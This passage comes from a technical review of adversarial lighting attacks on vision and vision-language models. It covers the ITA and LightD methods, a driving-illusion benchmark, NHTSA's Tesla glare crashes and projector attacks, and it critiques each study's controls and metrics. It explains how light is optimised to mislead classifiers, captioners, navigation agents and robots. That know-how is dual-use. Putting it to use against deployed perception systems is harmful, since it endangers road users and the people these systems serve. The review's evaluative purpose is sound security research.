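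*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of 14 misleading conditions, such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks, in 94 simulated road scenes. On average, these conditions lowered the accuracy of conventional lane detectors by 5.27%. Shadows lowered it most, by 7.20%. Driving systems built on vision-language models lost about 2% on a score that rates their answers, and blocked roads affected them more than shadows did.

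The shadows in this benchmark come in five preset strengths and are not optimized against a particular detector. The modest average drop suggests that ordinary shadows are far less harmful than Zhong's figures of 90% and more might imply, although finding lanes and labelling signs are different tasks. Small drops can still matter. The team also tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and LMDrive, a research system that uses a language model, in simulation and saw wrong decisions that led to accidents.

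Evidence from public roads comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. When NHTSA closed the first stage in March 2026, it counted nine crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In those it had reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

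According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning system might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera data, which it says eliminates the loss of performance under glare, but in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The investigation has since moved to a more detailed stage. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

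These crashes are evidence that difficult light can make a system fail on the road, but nobody arranged the light to mislead the system, some of the crashes involved fog or dust instead, and the reports don't mention misread signs. Nine crashes also can't show how often the system fails unless we know how far the cars drove in such conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions and in glare or direct sunlight.

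## Vision-language models and light sources added by a diffusion model

A new lamp in a living room changes every visible surface by a different amount, whereas a shadow or torch beam on a road sign changes one patch of a flat board. An attacker who has only a photograph of the room therefore needs a tool that can estimate all those changes. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used the diffusion model IC-Light to estimate them and attack vision-language models. They are a different team from Liu, Tao and colleagues, who relit rendered objects.

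Liu and colleagues' Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) places three lights in a photograph, uses IC-Light to repaint the photograph to match, and searches for the arrangement that most lowers the target model's confidence in the correct label. They posted two versions of the paper, with identical results, in March 2025 and presented it that October at ICCV, a computer-vision conference.

### How IC-Light relights a photograph

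A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, the program adds noise to real pictures and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and subtracts the model's predictions in small steps, guided by text or another image. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end.

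IC-Light also takes as input the photograph it relights. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, trained it on more than 10 million examples, most of them pairs that show the same object under two lights. About 4 million were renderings of 3D models, and a much smaller number came from light stages, rigs that photograph an object under one lamp at a time. For another 6 million, they took ordinary photographs, estimated the albedo, and added artificial shading and shadows to make a second version. The model had to recover the original photograph from the second version.

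A model trained this way can learn to change more than the light. To discourage that, the team used the fact that light adds up:

I(L₁ + L₂) = I(L₁) + I(L₂),

where I(L) is the image of an object under the light L. The name IC-Light stands for "Imposing Consistent Light". During training, the program splits the light around an object into two random parts and the model predicts the object's appearance under each part. The program then merges the two predictions and penalises any difference from the real picture under the full light. If the model turned a red toy blue under one of the parts, the merged picture would have the wrong colour.

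The rule holds for amounts of light, but not for the values in an image file. If one lamp gives a patch 0.3 units of light and another gives it 0.2, together they give 0.5. A typical image file would store these amounts as about 0.58, 0.48 and 0.73, and the first two don't add to the third. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala therefore merge the predictions with a small trained network instead of a plain sum. They also give this penalty only a tenth of the weight of the main training error. Training therefore encourages IC-Light to keep the light consistent but doesn't guarantee it, and nothing enforces the rule after training.

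On 50,000 unseen renderings, the rule reduces the model's error from the equivalent of about 25 grey levels per pixel to about 17. That is still about twice the common limit of 8 for noise attacks, but much of the error may be smooth, misjudged shading, which harms a classifier less than noise of the same size.

### Three lights in the picture plane

ITA describes each light by its horizontal and vertical position in the picture, its intensity and its radius, which makes twelve numbers for three lights. The brightness of the light map at a point z is

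F(z) = Σᵢ Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²),

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the centre of light i, Iᵢ its intensity and rᵢ its radius. A light with intensity 0.8 and radius 40 pixels contributes 0.8 at its centre, 0.49 at a distance of 40 pixels and 0.11 at 80 pixels. The soft edge avoids the sharp boundary of the circles and triangles in the sign attacks.

The search can place a light anywhere in the picture, with an intensity from 0.5 to 1 and a radius from 10 to 50 pixels. These limits rule out negative light, but they also leave most of the map dark. The tests use COCO photographs, many of which are 640 by 480 pixels. At that size, even three of the largest lights, placed well apart, leave about 70% of the map below one seventh of their peak brightness. IC-Light may then produce a dim scene with a few bright spots. The paper doesn't report how bright the relit photographs were, so general darkness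 may explain some of the errors, regardless of where the lights were placed.

Liu and colleagues describe the model as a decomposition of global illumination based on the rendering equation, the standard formula for how light travels through a three-dimensional scene. But their formula contains no depth or surface directions. A dog's nose and the wall three metres behind it get the same value of F if they are next to each other in the picture. The map also can't specify whether a lamp is in front of the dog, where it would light the dog's face, or behind it, where it would leave the dog in silhouette.

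IC-Light has to fill in this missing information from what it learned about typical scenes, and it may not follow the map closely. According to the page for the *IC-Light* code release, which Liu and colleagues cite, a user's choice of light direction only sets the starting latent, for example white on the left and black on the right. If ITA's map is used in the same way, the twelve numbers influence the lighting in the image but don't determine it, and a person who wanted to repeat the attack with real lamps wouldn't know where to put the lamps.

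### Searching without gradients

The targets are four versions of CLIP, a type of model with one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders produce embeddings in the same space, so the model can label a photograph by choosing the object name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on the list of names. ITA uses the 80 object names from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

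If V_t is the similarity to the correct name and V_j the similarity to name j, the attack tries to raise the loss

−log( exp(V_t) / Σⱼ exp(V_j) ).

Two penalties are meant to restrain it. The first, with a weight of 0.1, is the LPIPS distance between the original and the relit photograph. The second, with a weight of 0.01, applies when two lights are less than 50 units (in practice, mostly pixels) apart, and is meant to stop all three lights from merging into one.

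How much the penalties matter depends on whether the similarities are multiplied by a scaling factor before the loss is computed. Suppose the correct name has a similarity of 0.30 and the other 79 names have 0.18. If the light lowers the correct name's similarity to 0.20, the loss as printed rises by only about 0.1, while two lights 30 pixels apart would add a crowding penalty of 0.2. CLIP models usually multiply the similarities by about 100. With that factor, the same change would raise the loss by about 2.5, and both penalties would be minor. The paper doesn't mention such a factor.

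The printed formula also has a sign problem, because it adds the penalties to a loss that the attack maximises and so would reward visible changes and crowded lights. The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) repeats the formula. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the team chose the weights by looking at images and found that they gave natural results, but only the code could confirm this.

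Liu and colleagues treat IC-Light as a tool that supplies no gradients (the attack on captioning models in the next section does pass gradients through it). They search with CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which needs only a score for each attempt. It works as follows:

1. The program draws 20 lists of twelve numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and squeezes them into the allowed ranges.
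2. IC-Light relights the photograph once for each list, and CLIP provides the scores.
3. The program ranks the lists and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones.
4. It stretches the distribution in directions where good lists lie far from the centre, adjusts its overall width, and draws 20 new lists.

Step 4 lets the search learn which light settings work in combination. If a brighter light does harm only when it is also further left, the cloud of candidates tilts in that direction, and the search tries more lights that are both brighter and further left in later rounds. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, or 4,000 relit images per photograph, and stops early if the score no longer improves. It takes about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card.

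The team found that two lights worked better than three, although the main experiments used three. Because the minimum intensity is 0.5, the search can't switch off an unhelpful third light. A third light's extra parameters also make the search harder, as with the ellipses on road signs.

### Random light does half the damage

The test set contains 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories, chosen because the main object is clear. The control uses random lights and the same relighting model. In the names of the four CLIP models, B, L and G indicate increasing model size, and the final number is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into.

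| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Optimised lights | Share of the loss from random lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |

Optimised lights lower OpenCLIP's accuracy by 51 percentage points, while random lights alone lower it by 26. The paper reports a success rate of 54%, which is the share of all photographs that OpenCLIP gets wrong after the attack, including the 3% it already got wrong.

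The search adds between 9 and 25 points. With 300 photographs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 25 points, so the search clearly finds more harmful images than a random draw does. However, the paper doesn't state how many random lights each photograph received, so the table may compare one random light with a search that tried up to 4,000. As with ALA, the first round of the search, which tries 20 random lights per photograph, would provide a fairer baseline without extra computation.

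Some photographs also seem far more vulnerable than others. Random lights fooled OpenCLIP on about 27% of the photographs it had labelled correctly. If each new light had that same chance of fooling the model on every photograph, 20 random lights would fool it on more than 99% of them. Yet OpenCLIP still labelled 46% correctly after the full search. The model seems to label many photographs correctly under almost any arrangement of the three lights, and it would be useful to know what those photographs have in common, such as a large object or a distinctive outline.

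With only four models, trained in different ways, the test can't separate the effect of model size from that of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be slightly more resilient, and EVA-CLIP, the largest, does lose the least. But the two L/14 models, Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP, are the same size and lose 34 and 42 points, likely because they were trained on different collections of images and captions. Under random lights, OpenAI's model loses as many points as the much smaller OpenCLIP.

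The team also compared ITA with the triangle of shade and the circle of light from the sign attacks. The triangle lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 84% and the circle to 94%. A random relighting lowered accuracy more than either on all four models, even though both of those attacks search for a harmful position. This is partly because IC-Light repaints the whole scene, while the triangle and circle leave most of it unchanged. Those two attacks were also designed for pictures of a single sign.

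### Captions and questions

Liu and colleagues then gave the relit photographs to six models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored each caption on how well it matched the photograph's content and each answer on whether it was correct. The table shows the scores in percent for original photographs, random lights and optimised lights, in that order.

| Answering model | Image encoder | Captions | Questions |
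|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 78.6 / 69.0 / 63.7 | 68 / 59 / 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP | 72.1 / 69.2 / 61.6 | 64 / 50 / 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP | 70.2 / 66.4 / 53.9 | 45 / 40 / 19 |
| BLIP-2 | OpenAI CLIP | 75.1 / 67.4 / 60.9 | 63 / 48 / 38 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 75.0 / 69.5 / 62.0 | 54 / 51 / 33 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 76.5 / 69.0 / 63.2 | 68 / 57 / 44 |

The paper calls this a transfer attack, but the attacker optimised the lights against a CLIP image encoder and then tested them on models that use the same type of encoder. The results show that an attack on the encoder also degrades the larger model's text. They don't show that it would work on a model with an unrelated encoder, and the paper doesn't report any transfer from one CLIP version to another.

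EVA-CLIP lost only 14 points as a classifier, compared with 42 for OpenAI's CLIP, but the models built on it lost 21 and 24 points when answering questions, about the same as the 20 to 26 points lost by the others. This may be because many questions concern details such as colours, counts or small objects. The encoder can still recognise a dog in a relit photograph after the colour of its collar has changed, but an answer that correctly gives the new colour would count as wrong.

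Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Random lights lowered LLaVA-1.5's scores more than LLaVA-1.6's on captions, but less on questions. The question scores are all whole numbers, although the paper prints them with two decimals. Without rounding, that would be very unlikely for 300 questions, so the test may have used only 100. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ten points in either direction.

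### The missing neutral pass

IC-Light repainted both the randomly lit and the optimised photographs, but not the originals, so the table of CLIP results can't show how much of the 26-point loss under random lights comes from the light and how much from the repainting. Separating the two would require a neutral pass, the control described earlier in which the tool relights each photograph with its own original light, but Liu and colleagues don't report one. If OpenCLIP still scored 95% after a neutral pass, the light would be responsible for nearly all of the loss, whereas if it scored 75%, random light would explain only four points.

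Repainting is likely to do some damage. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala warn that diffusion models tend to change content at random, partly because they compress images into latents, and that fine detail is hard to keep. Their training method reduces these changes but does not remove them.

Other groups have found specific faults in IC-Light. *HumanOLAT* (2025) used the released model to relight photographs of six people. The results were generally plausible, but the model consistently changed details such as eye colour and the shape of the mouth, and it rarely painted the shadows that a head or an arm casts on the rest of the body. *Neural Gaffer* (2024), which introduces a rival relighting model, tested IC-Light with a light rotating around an object. The highlights moved inconsistently, and some regions hardly changed. *Training-Free Multi-View Extension of IC-Light for Textual Position-Aware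 Scene Relighting* (2025) adds that IC-Light was trained only on 2D images and has no way to keep several views of a scene consistent.

The search could make such faults worse. It looks through up to 4,000 repainted versions and favours the ones that confuse CLIP, whether through their light or through a damaged outline. So the additional loss under optimised lights isn't due only to light either. Chance may also contribute, because a diffusion model that starts from different noise can paint different details under the same light. The paper doesn't state whether the noise was fixed. Relighting each photograph several times with the same final lights and new noise would show whether the error depends on the lights or on the noise used in one repainting.

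ITA's light map can't produce a neutral pass because its three bright spots can't represent ordinary daylight. A blurred copy of the photograph's brightness would be a reasonable substitute. A simpler check is to compress each photograph into a latent and decode it without relighting. This would measure the damage from compression alone and take very little compute compared with the search.

Relighting may also have removed the original content of some photographs. Liu and colleagues judge from their examples that the meaning of the images didn't change, but they didn't ask people to label the relit photographs. It is therefore unclear how many of OpenCLIP's wrong labels, such as "oven", "kite" and "parking meter", are errors a person wouldn't make.

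### How natural do the images look?

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can also take in images, rated the photographs on a four-point scale. Its instructions covered visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely the image was to be an attack. The original photographs scored 3.65. These are the scores for the altered ones:

| Target model | Circle of light | Triangle of shade | Random lights | Optimised lights |
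|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 2.32 | 2.11 | 2.56 | 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP L/14 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 2.48 | 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 2.33 | 2.15 |

On OpenCLIP, where ITA is most effective, its images score the same for naturalness as those with the triangle of shade and lower than those with the circle. On the other three models, ITA scores higher than the triangle by 0.14 to 0.37 and higher than the circle by at most 0.08. The abstract's claim of "competitive naturalness" is fair, but the images lose about 1.5 points on a four-point scale, which is too much to support the paper's other claim that they are indistinguishable from real changes of light.

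Random relighting, without any search, causes most of that loss, lowering the score by 1.09 to 1.41 points, or 71% to 94% of the total. Either three arbitrary lights usually look odd in an everyday photograph, or GPT-4o is responding to the repainting itself. A neutral pass would help separate these explanations too.

The column for random lights also shows roughly how noisy the ratings are. Random lights don't depend on the model under attack, so the four scores should be nearly equal, but they range from 2.24 to 2.56. This spread may come from new random draws for each model or from inconsistent ratings, but it is larger than most of the differences between the attacks. Ranking the attacks by naturalness would require repeated ratings.

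### Newer models and moving agents

The answering models in Liu's test have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and are several generations old by 2026, so their scores can't be used as estimates for current systems. Repeating the test on a current commercial model would also require a different method, because ITA needs a similarity score for each of 80 labels and such a model may return only text. In that case, an attacker would have to search on an open encoder and rely on the resulting images also misleading the commercial model.

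Some newer work has moved from single photographs to agents that act on what they see. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, a CVPR 2026 paper, attacks navigation agents, which follow written instructions through a building. One version of the attack chooses a level of indoor light and keeps it constant for the whole route, while the other switches the lights on or off at critical moments. Both changes happen in ordinary homes, so they are easier to interpret than three bright spots in the picture plane. In tests on two navigation models and three tasks, the black-box attack made the agents fail more often and take less efficient routes.

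Robot arms have a similar problem. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, use an optimised spotlight called FLARE against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. According to the paper's full title, making such models robust to changes of light can leave them "blind to color". A robot that ignores colour to cope with a tinted lamp may be unable to pick out the red block when asked.

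## Captioning models and an optimised light map

ITA describes its lights with twelve numbers, and the relighting model IC-Light determines the rest. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LightD, an attack that also uses IC-Light but eventually adjusts every pixel of the image that controls the lighting. Most of LightD's damage comes from this per-pixel adjustment, so it is unclear whether the cause is still a change of light or something closer to pixel noise.

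LightD is a white-box attack on three captioning models: CLIPCap, BLIP and BLIP-2. The last two also answer questions about pictures.

### From two colours to a free light image

IC-Light can take its lighting from a text prompt or a background photograph, but either way it may also repaint the surroundings. To avoid this, Yang's team replaced the background photograph with a light map, an image containing only a smooth blend from one colour to another. A small program draws the map from a start colour, an end colour, a direction, and a weight that sets how much of the map the start colour fills.

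GPT-4o takes each photograph as input and proposes the two colours and the direction. Yang and colleagues present this as a way to get natural-looking light, but they prompt it for colours that make objects hard to tell apart, suggest black as an option, and specify that the result should "effectively obscure the details in the image". Light chosen this way may also hide the objects from people, in which case a wrong caption does not show a weakness in the captioning model.

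The first stage of the attack tunes the two colours and the weight, seven numbers in all. Each step moves every number in the direction that raises

J = caption error + similarity to the original,

where the caption error is the model's loss on the correct caption, and the similarity is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the relit and original photographs. The team added the second term to keep the images natural. But a CLIP embedding mainly reflects what a picture shows, so a garish picture of a dog can still be close to the original. The term also can't exceed 1, while the caption error has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in error always outweighs it.

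The second stage starts from the tuned map and adjusts each pixel value separately. At the program's default size of 512 by 512 pixels, given in Salt AI's *Simple Light Source*, the map has 786,432 values. In each step, LightD resizes the map to five different sizes, relights the photograph with each copy and adds up the gradients. It then raises or lowers every value in the map by the same small amount, depending on the gradient's sign. Noise attacks take the same kind of step, but on the photograph itself. The paper states no limit on how far a map pixel may move, and J has no term that rewards a smooth map.

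### Two accounts of IC-Light's gradients

Liu and colleagues, who built ITA, call IC-Light non-differentiable and search without gradients, whereas LightD relies on gradients computed through the same model. These accounts are compatible because a gradient can exist mathematically and still be hard to compute.

Each denoising step consists of a neural network and some arithmetic, and the encoder and decoder are networks too. The starting noise is random, but it is fixed once the program has drawn it. The chain rule therefore applies from the finished picture back to the light map, as it does for a learned renderer.

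Applying the chain rule takes a lot of memory because a program needs the intermediate results of every layer at every denoising step. These can exceed the 24 gigabytes on the graphics cards that Liu's team used. A program can save memory by taking fewer steps or by recalculating results when it needs them. Standard software for diffusion models often doesn't record these results at all, because ordinary users only want the picture. The map-drawing code that Salt AI documents has a similar limitation. It uses NumPy, a library that keeps no record for gradients, so Yang's team presumably had to rewrite that part to tune the colours. Their paper doesn't explain how they handled either problem.

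The number of parameters also affects the choice of method. Liu and colleagues note in their supplement that CMA-ES suits problems with about 3 to 300 variables. ITA's twelve parameters fall within that range, but a search without gradients would make little progress on the hundreds of thousands of pixels in a light map.

### What CIDEr measures

The main score for captions is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) introduced in *CIDEr*. It measures how closely a caption matches several captions that people wrote for the same picture. The formula, which *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out in full, turns each caption into a list of its phrases of one to four words. Each phrase gets the weight

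(its share of the phrases in the caption) × log(number of pictures / number of pictures whose human captions use it).

A phrase that appears everywhere gets a weight near zero, and a rare one gets a high weight. The score is the cosine similarity between the weighted lists, averaged over the human captions and the four phrase lengths.

Suppose a person captions one of 1,000 pictures "a dog catches a frisbee", and the comparison uses only single words. The word "a" has no weight because it appears for every picture. If "dog" appears for 50 pictures, "catches" for 20, "frisbee" for 10 and "with" for 500, the caption "a dog with a frisbee" has a similarity of 0.81 to the person's caption. Replacing "frisbee" with "hat", which appears for 20 pictures, lowers the similarity to 0.27.

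The usual software multiplies the result by ten, so good captions can score above 1. Even good captions match the human wording only loosely, because few captions share long phrases.

CIDEr is an imperfect measure of a lighting attack because the human captions describe the photograph before the attack. If the relit picture shows a white bus in deep red light, the caption "a red bus at night" is a reasonable description, but it loses points for both "red" and "at night". A fall in CIDEr therefore reflects both real errors and accurate descriptions of the new light.

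### The share due to lighting parameters

Yang's team ran each stage separately against BLIP-2 on 1,000 COCO photographs:

| What LightD optimised | CIDEr | Share of the full drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photographs) | 1.330 | – |
| Colours and weight only | 1.136 | 37% |
| Light image only | 0.868 | 89% |
| Colours and weight, then light image | 0.811 | 100% |

Tuning the colours and weight produces a little over a third of the full drop, while optimising the individual pixels of the light image produces nearly all of it, even without tuning the colours first.

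The 37% includes any damage from IC-Light's repainting and from the deliberately obscuring colours GPT-4o suggested, as well as the effect of tuning those colours. The paper reports no score for GPT-4o's suggestion before tuning or for a neutral pass. In ITA's captioning test on BLIP-2, random lights alone caused about half of the drop, so the untuned lights here may also have caused much of the damage.

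The paper's "random" comparison replaces GPT-4o's suggestion with random colours but still runs both stages of optimisation, so it isn't a random-lighting control. CIDEr ended at 0.829 with random colours and 0.811 with GPT-4o's suggestion, so the starting point hardly affects the score. Any advantage from GPT-4o would have to be in how the pictures look, and the evidence for that is a few examples and a small difference in NIQE.

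Yang and colleagues also adapted six older attacks to captioning. In the same BLIP-2 test, ALA's brightness curve lowered CIDEr to 1.178 and EdgeFool's sharpening lowered it to 0.899. When only its colours and weight were tuned, LightD did slightly more damage than ALA but less than the other five attacks. It did more damage than all six only after the second stage.

SemanticAdv came closest, at 0.835. It has no model of light and changes only two numbers, the hue and saturation of the whole picture. LightD's maps are coloured too, so tinting may explain much of its effect on captions, and some of the changed captions may correctly name the new colours.

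LightD's full effect varies widely between models. On COCO, it lowers CIDEr by 81% for CLIPCap (from 1.094 to 0.211), 63% for BLIP (from 1.355 to 0.502) and 39% for BLIP-2. EdgeFool lowers CLIPCap's score slightly further, to 0.200. The team tested LightD's stages separately only on BLIP-2, the least affected model, so each stage's share of the effect may be different for CLIPCap and BLIP.

### Answers to questions

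For question answering, the team used COCO and DAQUAR, an older collection of questions about pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Attack | COCO, BLIP | COCO, BLIP-2 | DAQUAR, BLIP | DAQUAR, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| ALA | 79.8 | 51.1 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| EdgeFool | 58.5 | 51.1 | 19.8 | 14.2 |
| SemanticAdv | 61.2 | 42.9 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
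| LightD | 58.3 | 40.3 | 11.7 | 8.5 |

LightD makes BLIP give wrong answers to about a third of the COCO questions that it previously got right. On BLIP, it beats the best rival, EdgeFool, by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 1,000 pictures. On DAQUAR, SemanticAdv harms BLIP-2 more than LightD does, but the DAQUAR results deserve little weight because both models got most of the questions wrong before any attack.

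We can't tell from these scores how much of the damage comes from light, because Yang and colleagues report the two stages separately only for captions. They also don't report whether a picture made for one model misleads another, so all the rates are for an attacker with full access to the target model.

### When attacked images score better than photographs

Yang and colleagues claim that LightD keeps its images natural, and they base this mainly on NIQE, for which lower is better. The scores contradict one another:

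| Test | Original photographs | LightD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CLIPCap | 9.530 | 8.650 |
| COCO captions, BLIP-2 | 9.516 | 8.352 |
| COCO captions, BLIP | 5.788 | 9.783 |
| COCO questions, BLIP | 5.788 | 5.720 |
| Flickr30K captions, BLIP | 5.621 | 9.823 |
| Flickr8K captions, BLIP | 5.635 | 5.926 |

For BLIP-2, the attacked images have better NIQE scores than the original photographs. An image can't look more natural than a real photograph in any sense that matters here, so NIQE must be measuring something else. This is probably fine texture, because IC-Light's decoder repaints all of it, which may remove grain and compression marks. Starting from random colours gave almost the same score as starting from GPT-4o's (8.475 against 8.352), as one would expect if NIQE depends on the repainting and not on the choice of light.

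The scores in the column for original photographs are also inconsistent. The unaltered COCO photographs all come from the same collection, yet they score about 9.5 in the tests of CLIPCap and BLIP-2 and 5.8 in those of BLIP. One possible explanation is that the three models take pictures of different sizes and the team resized the photographs before scoring them. This gap is larger than the change that most of the attacks cause.

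On BLIP, LightD's NIQE score rises to about 9.8 in two of the tests and stays near that of the originals in the other two. A change in processing, such as saving the images at another size, would explain this more easily than a real difference in how the images look. But if the score of 9.783 does measure quality, LightD's images there are no better than those of Jadena, an attack that adds pixel noise and scores 9.913. Either NIQE measures naturalness poorly in this experiment or the images for BLIP captions are badly damaged, and either would undermine the claim. The paper reports no ratings by people.

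### Light, or noise passed through a relighting model?

A light map with a free value at every pixel can still describe light, since sunlight through leaves and a projector's beam both have detailed patterns. LightD applies its changes through IC-Light rather than adding them directly to the photograph. IC-Light compresses the map, which discards some fine detail, and then repaints the scene with textures it learned in training, so a speckled map doesn't necessarily produce a speckled picture.

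The resized copies offer some further support for this view. LightD lowered BLIP-2's CIDEr to 0.954 with one copy of the map per step and to 0.811 with five. Having to work at several sizes should weaken a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions, but not a coarse pattern of light and dark. However, averaging five relit pictures also gives a steadier gradient, which would help any kind of attack.

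The argument for calling LightD's optimised light map noise starts with matte surfaces, where about nine numbers per colour channel (27 in total) describe nearly all the effect of soft, distant light. The first stage's two-colour blend has seven numbers, so richer light could do somewhat more harm than that stage did. The map has hundreds of thousands more numbers, but these would add very little unless they described sharp shadows or projected patterns. Placing those on objects requires depth or surface directions, which the map doesn't include.

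IC-Light also has no built-in rule that makes it treat the map as light. When Zhang, Rao and Agrawala split the light during training, they split only a small map of the surroundings, 32 by 32 pixels. LightD's map instead replaces the background picture, which enters the model separately and is never split in training. The training backgrounds were ordinary-looking scenes, not patterns optimised pixel by pixel. An optimised map could therefore act as an adversarial example against IC-Light itself and make it redraw an outline or change an object's colour. J does not penalise such changes, since it rewards caption errors whatever their cause.

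On balance, the first stage is a lighting attack, while the second is closer to a noise attack that uses a relighting model as a filter. The fall to 1.136 is therefore a better measure of how the lighting change affected BLIP-2 than the fall to 0.811, although it still includes the effect of the repainting.

The team could test this judgement by blurring each light map after the second stage until only its broad pattern remained, then relighting the photograph with it. If CIDEr stayed near 0.81, smooth light would be enough to degrade the captions after all, and a real lamp might come close to reproducing the effect. If CIDEr rose back towards 1.14, the damage would depend on fine detail in the map.

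## Real lamps and projectors

It is unclear whether a real lamp could cast one of LightD's optimised light maps. Experiments with actual lamps avoid this problem because anything the camera records is physically possible. They still may not show whether the light looks ordinary or whether searching for it contributed to the model's errors.

The effect of a lighting attack depends largely on whether the light is smooth or patterned. Smooth light, like that from a window or desk lamp, changes gradually across a scene, and its effect on an object follows the object's shape. The bulb on a robotic arm that lowered a volunteer's face-matching score gave smooth light. Patterned light has its own edges or colours, and a projector or a torch behind a paper cut-out can throw it onto any surface. Because a pixel records only the product of albedo and shading, a red triangle of light on a white wall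 can produce the same image as a pale red triangle painted there. Patterned light therefore works like a sticker that the attacker can switch off. A model fooled by it is vulnerable to added shapes, and that weakness may have little to do with lighting.

### White light, a random square and a searched square

In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) attacked a small network that sorts pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide. They first projected a dark grid with one lit square onto a printed picture of a horse. They chose the square's position and colour using differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and refines the best ones. The network's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. When the target was a toy car, the probability for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43% and that for "truck" rose from 11% to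 57%.

However, even without added light, the scores varied a great deal with the toy's distance from the camera and the direction it faced. For a second round, Nichols and Jasper blocked stray reflections with foam, dimmed the projector with a filter and projected a white background instead of a black one. They then photographed ten toy figures, one per category, without moving a figure between conditions. The table shows the average probability of the correct label.

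| Figure | Room light only | Plain white light | Random square | Searched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Car, bird, horse, ship | 1.000 | 0.999 or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

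Plain white light lowers the probability by an average of 0.64 across the six affected figures, and the searched square lowers it by 0.66, so added light alone explains nearly all of the average effect. Only the dog's probability drops much further with the searched square. The cat's and the frog's are slightly higher with it than under plain white light.

The averages slightly understate how well the search worked, because they include all 200 candidates it tried, even the poor early ones. The truck's lowest single score was 0.507 with a searched square, 0.634 with a random one and 0.729 under white light. However, the search had 200 chances to find a low score, while each of the other conditions had only 20 photographs.

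The large effect of white light should also be treated with some caution. Before recording each figure, Nichols and Jasper moved it to wherever the network recognised it best in room light. A position chosen for its high score under one light will tend to score lower under any other. The camera may have contributed too, since it changes its colour balance when light is added. The twenty photographs of the aeroplane under white light fit this explanation. Their average and spread match nineteen scores near 0.1 and one of 0.997, which could happen if the camera took one picture before its colour balance had adjusted.

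The experiment used only one toy per category, so it can't show whether cats in general are more vulnerable than horses or just this toy cat was. Nichols and Jasper also ran the photographs through a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and saw its top label change, but they report no scores for it. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) state that most classifiers tolerate even light from a projector, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 network was unusually fragile.

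In their own experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues used even light as the baseline, so that any further change came from the pattern. *CAPAA* (2025), a projector attack designed to work across classifiers and camera positions, also uses plain grey light as its baseline. Gnanasambandam and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label each time, which random light would rarely produce. They succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts: all 16 on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Rough cloth responds well to projected colours, while a shiny or strongly coloured surface leaves the attacker fewer colours to work with. The results are good evidence that patterned light can steer ImageNet classifiers, but the team concedes that the patterns can't be made unnoticeable.

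### Sunlight from a mirror

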